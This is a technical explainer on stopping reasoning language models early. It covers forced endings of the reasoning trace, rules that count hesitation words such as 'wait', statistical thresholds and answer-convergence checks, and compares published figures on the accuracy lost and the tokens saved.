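# Stopping a reasoning model early on hesitation words and settled answers: accuracy lost and compute saved

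## How a reasoning model can be stopped early

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Given a word problem, it sets up an equation, solves it, checks the result, tries a second method, and checks again. This intermediate text is the *reasoning trace*. The model ends the trace with a special token, the end-of-thinking marker, and then writes its response to the user.

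Models answer better, on average, when they may write a longer trace, but a good part of the trace often doesn't change the answer. Dong, Qin and Shah note in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) that on mathematics benchmarks, the answer a model would give if interrupted typically stops changing after about 60 percent of the reasoning steps. Early stopping interrupts the model before it would end the trace itself and makes it answer from what it has written so far. The signs that this is safe can come from the visible output, either as hesitation words such as "wait" or "hmm", or as short answers, requested along the way, that stay the same.

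Stopping a reasoning model early saves compute because the model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. When Dong and colleagues shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the mean response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens generated. The larger Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 932 reasoning tokens for grade-school word problems, 3,575 for competition mathematics and 4,943 for graduate-level science questions. The final answer alone takes between four and ten tokens for the same questions.

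Providers charge for the whole chain of thought. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* includes it in the output price, which for qwen4-max is 30 yuan per million tokens, three times the input price. At that rate a trace of 5,000 tokens costs 0.15 yuan, and a service that answers a million such questions a day spends 150,000 yuan daily on reasoning.

Customers of the large American companies pay for the trace without seeing it. OpenAI's developer page *Reasoning models* gives a sample bill in which 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's equivalent page for the Claude models, customers can get at most a summary of the trace. Researchers who cannot read the trace cannot look for "wait" in it, copy it, or insert a marker into it, so they work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Almost all the evidence on early stopping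 comes from open-weight models of up to about 32 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far it applies to the strongest commercial systems.

A customer of a closed model can ask for less reasoning effort or set a hard cap on output. Cutting off the text is not enough, because if an OpenAI model hits the cap while still reasoning, the customer may pay for the tokens and receive no answer.

### The forced ending

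A *forced ending* fixes this by inserting the end-of-thinking marker from outside. Training has taught the model that an answer comes after the marker, so it normally answers at once, from whatever reasoning stands before it. The same operation on a copy of the trace gives a preview of the answer without committing to it. Dong and colleagues do it like this:

1. The model has written some number of reasoning tokens, say 512. The serving software copies the question and those 512 tokens.
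2. It appends the end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final answer:" to the copy.
3. The model continues the copy, always taking the most probable next token, until the first line break or for 48 tokens at most. The result is a *provisional answer*.
4. A rule decides. If it accepts, the user gets the provisional answer and the reasoning ends there. If not, the software throws the copy away and the model resumes the original trace at token 513.

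The original trace never changes, so the model can be asked for an answer any number of times. Each request requires generating the few tokens of the short answer and, on some servers, processing the whole trace again.

The technique goes back to *budget forcing*, which Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) introduced with s1, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. If the trace exceeds a chosen length, the software appends the end-of-thinking marker and the model answers. If the model is about to finish too soon, the software blocks the marker and appends "Wait", and the model keeps reasoning, often correcting a mistake. Lengthening traces this way raised s1's score from 50 to 57 percent on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul later tried budget forcing on other model families and found that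 it helps only in some cases.

Serving software now commonly lets users shorten a reasoning trace by forcing it to end. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes a version that uses two calls. The first call generates text up to the limit. If the trace has not ended by then, the program appends a prompt, and the second call generates the answer. In Qwen's sample output, the inserted prompt is written in the model's own voice and ends "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now", followed by the end-of-thinking marker. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes a counter inside the server that forces the marker once the limit is reached, with an allowance of 10 percent so that the model can finish its sentence.

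A forced ending does not always end the reasoning. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) searched the responses after forced endings for reappearing thinking tags and words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". They found such signs in nearly half of the earliest stops for Qwen3.5-4B and in almost none for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The word search can flag finished answers, since "actually" can appear in them too, but vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap between the two models. When the reasoning continues after a forced ending, the extra tokens offset part of the saving.

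Asking for a short answer can also lower accuracy, because some models do much of their reasoning after the marker. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 writes only 153 reasoning tokens on average for a grade-school problem, then solves the problem in its response. It gets 79 percent right when it can write a full response, but got 66 percent when Dong and colleagues asked for a bare answer straight after its complete trace. For the Qwen3 models, the two figures are within 2 points of each other on three of the benchmarks they ran. Provisional answers therefore give a fair estimate of final accuracy for models that finish thinking before the marker, but underestimate it for models that continue afterward.

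### One question, seven provisional answers

An example from the records of Dong and colleagues shows how stopping early can go right or wrong. The problem is to find Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The 18 parts of the ratio make 162, so one part is 9, Allen is 99 today, and the answer is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens before it ended its trace by itself. Letting the model finish in this way is called *full reasoning*, and it is the reference for everything that follows. The researchers also requested a provisional answer at seven points during the reasoning, called *checkpoints*.

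| Reasoning tokens written | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

With little or no reasoning, the model gives Allen's age today, presumably because it did the division but did not add the ten years. With more reasoning, it gives two more wrong answers before reaching the correct one, 109, by token 512. In the second half of the trace, it only confirms this answer. Stopping at token 512 and giving a single short answer uses 517 tokens, 51 percent fewer than the 1,065 used for full reasoning and its answer. Stopping at token 256 would save more tokens but return 112, which is wrong.

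While the model is still writing, nothing in the table shows that token 512 is the right place to stop. The answer there, 109, is new, but so were 112 and 119 when they appeared. Stopping at the first matching pair of answers also fails, because the first two answers are both 99, which is wrong.

A *lost answer* is a question that the model answers correctly with full reasoning but not when stopped early. Stopping early can also preserve a correct answer that further reasoning would have changed to a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question on which gpt-oss-20b first judged options A and B both correct, then thought of a possible exception for trade secrets, dropped A, and never returned to the correct answer. Stopping the model before it thought of the exception would have kept its answer correct. Across their models and benchmarks, between 1 and 21 percent of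 later attempts failed after an earlier correct one.

The change in accuracy is the difference between the two effects:

$$\text{accuracy of full reasoning} - \text{accuracy with stopping} = \text{share lost} - \text{share rescued}$$

If stopping early loses the correct answer on 5 percent of all questions and rescues 3 percent, accuracy falls by only 2 points, which hides most of the lost answers. Counting lost answers directly, as Dong and colleagues do, avoids this. The fall in accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers lost. Stopping early on questions that full reasoning gets wrong saves compute without lowering accuracy.

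### The four parts of a stopping method

Nguyen and colleagues describe the proposed methods, which look very different from one another, as one loop with four parts. After each new token, a *checkpoint function* determines whether to check the trace at that point. If so, a *verifier* computes something about the trace so far, and a *stopping rule* uses the result to determine whether to stop. If the rule is met, the *stopping intervention*, usually the end-of-thinking marker, makes the model answer; otherwise, the model writes its next token. The table gives the first three parts for some methods, with the settings that Nguyen and colleagues used. The simplest case is the fixed token limit, which sets one maximum length for every question.

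| Method | Where it looks | What it measures | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed token limit | Once, at the limit | Length of the trace | Always |
| DEER | At "wait" and "but" | Probability the model gives to the tokens of a short trial answer | Average of at least 0.95 |
| Answer Convergence | Every 128 tokens | Provisional answer | Ten matching answers in a row |
| Thought Calibration | Every 64 tokens | The model's internal activations | A trained classifier's score passes a calibrated threshold |

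Each part can fail on its own. A checkpoint function that triggers only on "but" creates no checkpoints in a trace without that word. A verifier that reads internal activations takes little compute to run because it needs no trial answer, but it has to be trained and may not transfer to another model or another kind of question. The stopping rule sets the trade-off between tokens saved and correct answers lost. Ten matches at intervals of 128 tokens take more than 1,060 tokens to collect, so Answer Convergence with this setting could not have shortened the ages trace. With only two matches required, it stops at token 128 with the wrong number, as the table of provisional answers shows.

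### Suppressing hesitation words, and retraining

All of these methods leave the text before the stopping point as the model would have written it, unlike two other ways to shorten reasoning.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoWait, which bans hesitation words while the model writes. Before the model chooses each token, the software sets the scores of "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check" and a dozen similar words to a large negative value, so the model has to use other words. This changes the trace, but the model still ends it on its own, with no checkpoint where the software decides whether to stop. With Qwen3-32B, the output became 13 to 16 percent shorter on three mathematics competitions, and accuracy rose by 2 points on one and fell by 1 to 2 points on the others. Two points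 on a thirty-problem competition is less than one problem per run, so these results show no clear effect on accuracy.

A model can be retrained to stop early. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) finds where the answer became stable in completed traces and trains the model to produce its end-of-thinking marker there. On 500 competition problems, Qwen3-4B then wrote 40 percent fewer tokens and lost half a percentage point of accuracy, without run-time monitoring. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes another retrained model, whose complete traces come close to the accuracy that stopping with perfect hindsight would give. These results are strong, and retraining may be the better choice for an operator with the resources to train and re-test a model. A stopping rule leaves the weights unchanged, and the operator can tighten it, loosen it or switch it off for a particular kind of question.

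## What hesitation words show and how to stop on them

Hesitation words are the easiest sign to act on because they already appear in the trace, and counting them requires no trial answer or trained classifier. But a model writes "wait" in three different situations, and stopping is right in only two of them.

### Three meanings of "wait"

When a model writes "wait", it often already has its answer and is checking it. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the point in the trace where the probability of the answer jumps. After the jump, the word usually starts a check, as in "Wait, but let me double-check", and stopping there loses little accuracy. *First Try Matters* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much text such checks take. Averaged over eight models, everything after the first candidate answer took between 17 and 48 percent of the tokens and raised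 accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Most reconsiderations did not change the answer, and the models reconsidered more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Hesitation words can also appear when a model is stuck. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes the trace of a small model trying to find a length in a triangle inscribed in a circle. Three times the model derived that the product of two lengths is zero, noticed that this didn't help, and tried again with "Wait" or "Alternatively".

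Some stuck models have already found the right answer. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model looking for the smallest m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 289. It correctly found 110. While checking, it miscalculated 289 × 217 as 63,013 instead of 62,713, so the check failed and it kept reconsidering the correct answer. More of the same reasoning is unlikely to help here, and forcing the model to stop may get it to give that answer. If the question lacks information, it is better for the model to decline or ask for what is missing.

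Finally, "wait" can begin a real correction. In the ages problem, a model that has just computed 99 might write "Wait, the question asks for the age in ten years" and go on to the correct answer, 109. Stopping there would return 99. The model's line is invented, but *Oops, Wait* lists "Wait, but actually ..." among the typical phrases before the jump.

The word alone does not separate these cases. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined a model's internal features just before "wait" and found that different features led to different continuations: starting over, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty or double-checking. The words that follow help a little, but "let me think again" could open either a needless check or a correction. Sorting by the jump works well on finished traces, but while the model is still writing,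 its final answer is unknown, so nobody can tell whether the jump has already happened.

### How researchers build word lists

A rule that counts hesitation words needs a word list, and published lists differ widely. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) repeats earlier measurements with their original lists: ten words for DeepSeek-R1, five patterns and seven keywords from two other projects, 17 words for NoWait, and 35 for another suppression method. One published dictionary for detecting self-doubt does not include "wait".

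Wang and colleagues built the NoWait list from word frequency. They ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on the AIME 2025 competition, split the traces at blank lines and took the most frequent words. They then searched each model's vocabulary for every token that contains one of these words, and manually removed accidental matches such as "Ohio" for "oh". The 17 words on the list include "now", "any", "other" and "again", which also appear in ordinary reasoning. This overlap probably does little harm when the words are banned, but it adds noise when they are counted.

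*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) uses a longer list of 50 markers for models whose weights have been rounded to save memory. The method lowers the markers' scores by a fixed amount rather than banning them. The list leaves out "So" because it helps a model conclude. The traces became 12 to 23 percent shorter with no loss of accuracy, while the same penalty on random tokens changed almost nothing, so much of the hesitation was unnecessary, at least in these models. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) needs only six entries, including "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But let me", because its markers only trigger a further check.

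For *TrigReason*, Zhao and colleagues looked for phrases that show a model is stuck. They generated 960 traces with two small models and had QwQ-32B mark the steps where the reasoning hesitated or stalled. From the common phrases in those steps, they kept the ones that consistently express hesitation. The list includes both single words, such as "hmm" and "perhaps", and longer phrases, such as "let me reconsider" and "I think I made a mistake".

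In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked more narrowly for signs that a question cannot be answered. They took 200 grade-school word problems and made an unanswerable version of each by deleting everything except the final question. One such version asks how much a woman earns at the farmers' market every day, without mentioning what she sells. Four models reasoned about both versions of each problem, which gave 800 pairs of traces. The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell the two kinds of trace apart from phrases of two to four words.

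The classifier relied consistently on 740 phrases. Most were neutral or tied to particular problems, and Xie and colleagues kept the 102 that plainly express uncertainty. These fall into three groups: impossibility ("cannot determine"), speculation about what the user meant ("perhaps intended") and, the largest group, lack of information ("missing information"). They left out phrases with "wait" and "maybe" because these are also common in traces on answerable questions. Adding them in a test did not consistently improve the stopping rules, and the phrases with "wait" led to more mistaken stops on two of four mathematics benchmarks.

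### Counting words against a threshold

In *TrigReason*, a small model writes most of the trace, and a larger model writes the next step whenever three steps in a row contain a hesitation word. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the small one and QwQ-32B as the larger one, this trigger raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23 to 30 percent, although it fired in fewer than 5 percent of steps. An operator who has a larger model can therefore do better by having it write the next step than by stopping the stuck model.

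Most counting rules use a density, the number of hesitation words divided by the number of tokens:

$$d = \frac{\text{hesitation words in the window}}{\text{tokens in the window}}$$

Suppose the software stops the model when the density of hesitation words in the last 256 tokens exceeds 0.025. Because 0.025 × 256 = 6.4, it stops the model once those tokens include at least seven hesitation words.

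A stopping rule can count hesitation words over a recent window or over the whole trace, and the choice affects when it stops the model. For example, a model might write 3,072 tokens with 31 hesitation words, then get stuck and write 12 more hesitation words in the next 256 tokens. The density in the last window is 12/256, or 0.047, well above the threshold. Over the whole trace, it is 43/3,328, or 0.013, which is too low to trigger a stop. A short window detects late trouble sooner, but it can also react to a brief burst of doubt that the model might have resolved by itself.

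Choosing the threshold is harder. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.025, checked every 256 tokens, for all five models in their version of Statistical Early Stopping. But some models output "wait" far more often than others, so the same threshold can be strict for one and meaningless for another. Xie and colleagues instead derived the threshold from the model's own traces.

### Statistical Early Stopping

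Their method is meant for a service that receives both well-posed questions, which have an answer, and ill-posed ones, which lack necessary information. It should stop reasoning on ill-posed questions and almost never on well-posed ones. After a stop, the operator can ask the user for the missing information or return "I don't know". The operator can set the threshold using only well-posed questions, without guessing how users will phrase ill-posed ones.

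Xie and colleagues record the position of every uncertainty phrase in the trace. After each match they skip at least five words, so that overlapping phrases count once. They propose two stopping rules, and the one they call Maxwise works with the density over the whole trace so far:

1. The model reasons about *n* well-posed questions. Xie and colleagues used 200 grade-school problems.
2. The software computes the density at tokens 250, 500, 750 and so on, and keeps the highest value for each trace.
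3. It sorts these maxima. For a permitted share α of mistaken stops, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest maximum, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 200 questions and α = 5 percent, *k* is 191.
4. On a new question, the software stops the model as soon as the density exceeds the threshold at any checkpoint.

The chance of stopping a well-posed question by mistake is then at most α. If the new trace comes from the same kind of question as the 200 old ones, its maximum density is equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks. The software can stop it only if that maximum ranks above 191, which has a probability of 10/201, just under 5 percent. Checking the density many times does not weaken the guarantee, because the calibration already uses the highest density in each trace.

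The other rule tests whether phrases arrive faster than usual. It treats them as a renewal process, a standard model for events separated by random gaps, like the failures of a light bulb that someone replaces each time. From the calibration traces come the mean gap between phrases, μ, and its standard deviation, σ. If a new trace has $N_t$ phrases by token *t*, the test statistic is

$$Z_t = \frac{N_t - t/\mu}{\sqrt{t\,\sigma^2/\mu^3}}$$

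The numerator is how far the number of phrases exceeds the number expected for a well-posed question, and the denominator is the usual spread of that difference. For long traces on well-posed questions, $Z_t$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a large value suggests that the question may not be well posed.

The software tests every 250 tokens, and any test can raise a false alarm, so each one must use a significance level stricter than 5 percent. The Šidák correction sets that level to $1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/m}$ for *m* tests. With eight tests, the level is 0.64 percent, and the software stops the model when $Z_t$ exceeds 2.49. For example, if μ and σ are both 200 tokens, a model answering a well-posed question should produce five phrases on average by token 1,000, with a standard deviation of 2.24. Ten phrases would give a $Z_t$ of 2.24, so the model would continue, but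 eleven would give 2.68, and the software would stop it.

The renewal rule has no exact guarantee. The theory assumes independent gaps and the correction assumes independent tests, but neither the gaps nor the tests are independent in a model's text. The number of tests also depends on the length of the trace, which is unknown in advance, so Xie and colleagues use the median length of the calibration traces. They call the result a practical approximation.

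They tested both rules on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table compares the rules with a length limit calibrated the same way. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of well-posed questions stopped by mistake, and the second is the percentage of ill-posed questions stopped.

| Questions | Length limit | Renewal rule | Maxwise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC (grade-school problems) | 4.5 / 32 | 3.8 / 70 | 5.4 / 71 |
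| UMWP (shorter arithmetic problems) | 0.6 / 9 | 2.9 / 47 | 5.5 / 49 |
| MiP (algebra, probability, trigonometry) | 20.7 / 62 | 1.1 / 71 | 3.2 / 73 |
| MMLU (high-school and college mathematics) | 12.9 / 40 | 0.8 / 66 | 2.6 / 75 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.4 / 32 | 1.4 / 25 | 2.6 / 32 |

Without any rule, the models declined to answer fewer than 10 percent of the ill-posed mathematics questions. The phrase rules stopped the models on about half to three quarters of these questions and saved 38 to 70 percent of the tokens on them. Mistaken stops stayed close to 5 percent or well below it, even though the calibration used only grade-school problems. The length limit cuts off many harder questions that the model could have answered, because they need longer traces. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations were no better at avoiding mistaken stops. They stopped 31 to 44 percent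 of the well-posed questions on MiP and MMLU.

The rules work less well on UMWP, where many traces end before the first check at token 250, and on science. Part of the weakness on science comes from the test itself. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Pro review 50 of the "ill-posed" GPQA questions, and it judged seven still answerable. The mathematics results may somewhat overstate how well the rules work, since facts deleted from a problem are easier to notice than what is missing from real users' vague requests.

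Xie and colleagues also present the method as suitable for commercial models because it reads only text. But it needs the raw reasoning trace, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not show their customers.

The method saves almost no compute on well-posed questions, by design. A model that has found the answer and keeps rechecking it rarely writes "cannot determine", so the method doesn't stop it. Nguyen and colleagues found that their version kept accuracy on ordinary benchmarks but shortened traces very little.

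### Path deviation monitoring

A word list can miss phrases and needs revising for each kind of question. When Xie and colleagues rebuilt theirs from science questions, only 16 of the 51 new phrases were on the old list. Guan and colleagues avoid lists by measuring how uncertain the model is about each next token. The measure is entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\log p_i(v)$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token *v* at position *i*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. In 45.9 million tokens from three models, the 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. Most of it came from a small number of tokens, mainly words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". The average entropy of a passage therefore works as a rough count of its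 hesitation words.

The path deviation index compares the recent average with the average over the whole trace:

$$R_i = \frac{\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=i-W+1}^{i} H_j}{\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} H_j}$$

The window *W* is 512 tokens. The index is about 1 when the model is as uncertain as it has been over the whole trace, and the software forces it to stop when the index exceeds 2.0. For instance, if entropy averages 0.30 over the whole trace, a recent average of 0.45 gives an index of 1.5 and the model continues, while a recent average of 0.63 gives 2.1 and it stops. The software checks the index only at certain boundary symbols, which usually mark the end of a unit of reasoning. When Guan and colleagues checked it at every token instead, average accuracy in their test on a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 75.5 to 72.7 percent.

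Dividing by the trace's own average keeps the rule from triggering just because a model says "wait" all the time. It also makes the rule slow to act, because the entropy in the window is part of the total, so the index can never be larger than *i*/*W*. The index cannot exceed 2.0 before token 1,024, and the ages trace, with 1,060 tokens, would almost certainly have run to its end. For the index to exceed 2.0 at token 5,120, the last tenth of the trace so far must contain more than a fifth of all the entropy.

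Guan and colleagues tested the rule on eight models, two of them much larger than most in this literature. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven mathematics and science benchmarks for four of the models, with the reduction in generated tokens in brackets. The comparison is DEER, which stops the reasoning when the model is confident in a trial answer.

| Model | Full reasoning | Path deviation | DEER |
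|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.2 | 61.8 (5%) | 59.9 (16%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67.6 | 75.5 (8%) | 72.5 (13%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 68.8 | 71.5 (1%) | 68.0 (18%) |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 87.6 | 89.7 (2%) | 89.1 (8%) |

Accuracy rose on all eight models, by about 5 points on average for the six distilled ones (smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1) and by about 2 points for the two Qwen3 models. The method can correct reasoning traces that have gone wrong, but it saved little compute, between 1 and 8 percent.

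Some of the gain probably comes simply from making the model answer before it runs out of tokens. The distilled models could generate at most 16,384 tokens, and on hard mathematics the 7-billion-parameter model averaged more than 10,000, so many of its traces must have hit the cap without giving an answer. Any method that forced an answer before the cap would get some of those problems right. A generous fixed limit would test this, but the two fixed-budget methods in the study skip or cut off most of the reasoning. The window of 512 and the threshold of 2.0 were also the best values in a sweep that seems to have used the same benchmarks.

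Still, the rule works as intended in the printed traces. In the example with m⁴ + 1, the software forced an ending while the model was writing out doubts about its answer, and the model returned 110. On another problem, a model had tried the correct number base, 20, and wrongly rejected it. After the forced ending, it tried 20 again and got the multiplication right.

### Hesitation words in failed stops

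If hesitation words are a reliable sign of what a model is doing, they should differ between kinds of failure. Nguyen and colleagues checked this for stops that led to wrong answers. They call a stop too early if the model had not yet reached a reliable answer. In a collapse, the model passes a point where stopping would have given the right answer, then goes wrong and does not recover. A trace is noisy if the answer switches between right and wrong at least ten times within 32 consecutive stopping positions.

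The table gives the lowest and highest share of hesitation words found for each of two models. The last column converts these shares into the expected number of hesitation words in a 256-token window, for comparison with the seven that the 0.025 threshold requires.

| Model | Type of failure | Share of tokens | Words per 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Too early (lowest) | 1.11% | 2.8 |
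| gpt-oss-20b | Collapse (highest) | 2.38% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Too early (lowest) | 0.46% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Noisy (highest) | 0.78% | 2.0 |

A high count of hesitation words points to a collapse in gpt-oss-20b and to a noisy trace in Qwen3.5-4B. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the words are not a reliable way to classify failures. One threshold also cannot serve both models, because the highest share in the table for Qwen3.5-4B is below the lowest for gpt-oss-20b. A threshold of 1 percent would flag the typical failure of every type in gpt-oss-20b and of none in Qwen3.5-4B. The average failed trace in either model would not reach 0.025.

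Stops that came too early have the fewest hesitation words in both models. A lack of hesitation words is therefore not evidence that the model has finished. It may still be working through the problem and not have reached the part where it expresses doubt. Nguyen and colleagues read 12 of these traces with help from GPT-6 Astra, and in eight of them the correct result, or an equivalent, first appeared near the examined stop.

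Collapses are also hard to see in the text. In four of the 14 that the researchers read, the model visibly moved away from an earlier answer, as it did when it thought of the trade-secret exception. In seven, the model kept the same answer in writing, although a forced ending no longer produced the correct one. The other three were unclear. These samples are small, but they suggest that better word lists would not solve the problem.

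## Stopping when the provisional answer no longer changes

Unlike hesitation words, a provisional answer shows what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning now. If the software asks for one at several checkpoints and gets the same answer each time, such as 109, further reasoning will often end in that answer too, so the model can stop. This rule can save at most the compute the model would have used after its answer settled. It can also reduce accuracy, because a model that repeats a wrong answer for long enough will be stopped before it can reach the correct one.

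### How early answers settle

A provisional answer has *settled* if every later provisional answer in the same trace repeats it. Researchers can check this only once the trace is finished, so they cut it at many points, force an answer at each cut and find where the answer stops changing. In published results, that point ranges from a fifth of the way through the trace to near its end.

The figure that Dong and colleagues quote for mathematics, 60 percent of the reasoning steps, comes from Liu and Wang's *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025). They split each trace into sentences and forced the model to answer after each one. If the answer settled at the seventh of ten sentences, the trace got a ratio of 0.7. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the ratios peaked near 0.8 on grade-school problems and on the 500 competition problems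 of MATH-500, and near 0.9 on AIME and graduate-level science. On short factual questions they peaked near zero, so the model usually had its final answer before it began to reason. The 60 percent figure appears in the abstract of the preprint but not in that of the conference version. It may be an average, which would lie below the peak if some answers settle very early.

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) identified the first step where the provisional answer matches the model's final answer, even if it later changes and then changes back. Across five models and five benchmarks in mathematics and science, 41 to 52 percent of the reasoning tokens came after that step.

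Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning on four kinds of task. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 percent of queries and wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. The table shows that results for this model vary widely by task. Its last column ignores brief flips by accepting a new answer only once it has lasted several sentences.

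| Task | Traces whose answer never changes | Changes per trace | Changes per trace, ignoring brief flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19% | 7.15 | 1.64 |

The headline figures seem to exclude brief flips in the answer too. With them included, the answer changes in roughly 40 percent of queries, and the model writes about 550 tokens after the last change. The token figure also seems to cover only queries whose answer changed. For tool choice that would be about a dozen queries out of 1,000, yet they count for a quarter of the average. The separate results for each task are more useful. The model writes about 1,190 tokens after the last lasting change in mathematics, 870 in multiple choice and 110 for search queries.

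Brown and colleagues cut 500 Qwen3-4B traces on MATH-500 at up to 40 points each and looked for the first provisional answer that was correct and stayed correct at every later cut. Such an answer existed in 87.8 percent of the traces, and in half of those it appeared within the first 21.1 percent of the text.

| Measured by | The answer must equal | It must last to the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
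| Liu and Wang | The model's final answer | Yes | After about 60% of the sentences, in mathematics |
| Min and colleagues | The model's final answer | No | 41–52% of tokens still to come |
| Datta and colleagues | The model's final answer | Yes, apart from brief flips | 760 tokens still to come |
| Brown and colleagues | The correct answer | Yes | After 21.1% of the trace (median) |

The amount of text counted as waste depends on whether the correct answer has to last. Brown and colleagues show a trace on a pie-chart problem in which the correct answer, 107 degrees, first appears at token 1,235, changes to 106, and then stays at 107 from token 1,573 on. Of 498 traces, 457 gave a correct provisional answer at some point, and in 121 of those a correct answer later changed to a wrong one. A measure based on the first match counts the text between the first correct answer and the settled one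 as waste, although stopping at the first match is safe only by luck.

Whether settling is measured against the model's own final answer or the correct one matters for problems the model fails to solve, because its answer may keep changing until the end. A measure based on the model's final answer counts such traces as settling late, while the measure of Brown and colleagues leaves them out. Their problems were also easier than most of those that Min and colleagues used, and a median gives long traces no extra weight, unlike a share of all tokens. An operator should therefore measure settling on the questions and model in use rather than rely on a published average.

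Brown and colleagues also estimated that stopping each trace at its first lasting correct answer, and letting traces without one run on, would have cut the average length from 4,809 to 2,065 tokens and raised accuracy from 94.0 to 95.4 percent. No practical stopping rule can do this, because it requires knowing both the rest of the trace and the correct answer.

### Several identical answers in a row

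Liu and Wang turned their measurement into a rule that they call Answer Consistency, which Min and colleagues list as Answer Convergence. At every sentence boundary the software forces a provisional answer on a copy of the trace. If $a_i$ is the answer at checkpoint *i*, it stops the model as soon as

$$a_i = a_{i-1} = \dots = a_{i-k+1}$$

Liu and Wang set *k* to 10. The table shows accuracy with full reasoning and with the stopping rule, and the token reduction in brackets.

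| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (short factual questions) | 35.0 → 38.4 (37%) | 41.6 → 43.0 (45%) |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 89.4 → 87.6 (18%) | 96.8 → 89.0 (55%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0 → 55.0 (75%) | 98.0 → 59.0 (77%) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3 → 14.1 (77%) | 25.3 → 15.2 (81%) |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 13.3 (82%) | 76.7 → 20.0 (81%) |

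The abstract's claim of little or no loss of accuracy is true only of the factual questions and, for one of these two models, roughly true of grade-school mathematics. On factual questions, reasoning can even replace a right answer with a wrong one. Asked who voices Nala in *The Lion King*, the distilled model first gave Moira Kelly, the right answer, then rejected it and ended with Julie Kavner. On harder problems, ten sentences without a change in the answer are not enough. The distilled model stopped after an average of 496 tokens on MATH-500, a quarter of its usual length, and by then it may only have restated the problem and made a guess. That guess can easily stay the same while the model sets up equations for ten sentences, because those sentences don't deal with the result.

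Min and colleagues divided traces into longer steps, usually of 200 to 1,000 characters, and looked for the first place where three consecutive steps gave the same answer. Averaged over their five models and five benchmarks, that answer was wrong 64 percent of the time. In 55 percent of the wrong cases, full reasoning went on to reach the correct answer, so roughly a third of all stops would have lost a correct answer. On two hard benchmarks, they also varied the required number of repetitions from one to eight. Requiring more repetitions prevented some of the bad stops, but no setting both preserved accuracy and saved much compute.

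The ages problem, with its provisional answers of 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109, shows both sides of this trade-off. Stopping after two identical answers in a row gives 99, which is wrong. Stopping after three gives the correct answer, 109, at token 1,024. The reasoning up to that point and the seven provisional answers, at about five tokens each, total 1,059 tokens, six fewer than the 1,065 used by the full reasoning and its answer.

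Stopping after two identical answers fails here because of the early guess. If the software first checks at token 128 instead of before any reasoning, two identical answers first occur at tokens 512 and 768. The model then returns 109 after 793 tokens, including the checks, which is a quarter fewer than full reasoning uses. Setting a minimum length before the first check guards against such guesses with little extra compute, although a wrong answer can also repeat later.

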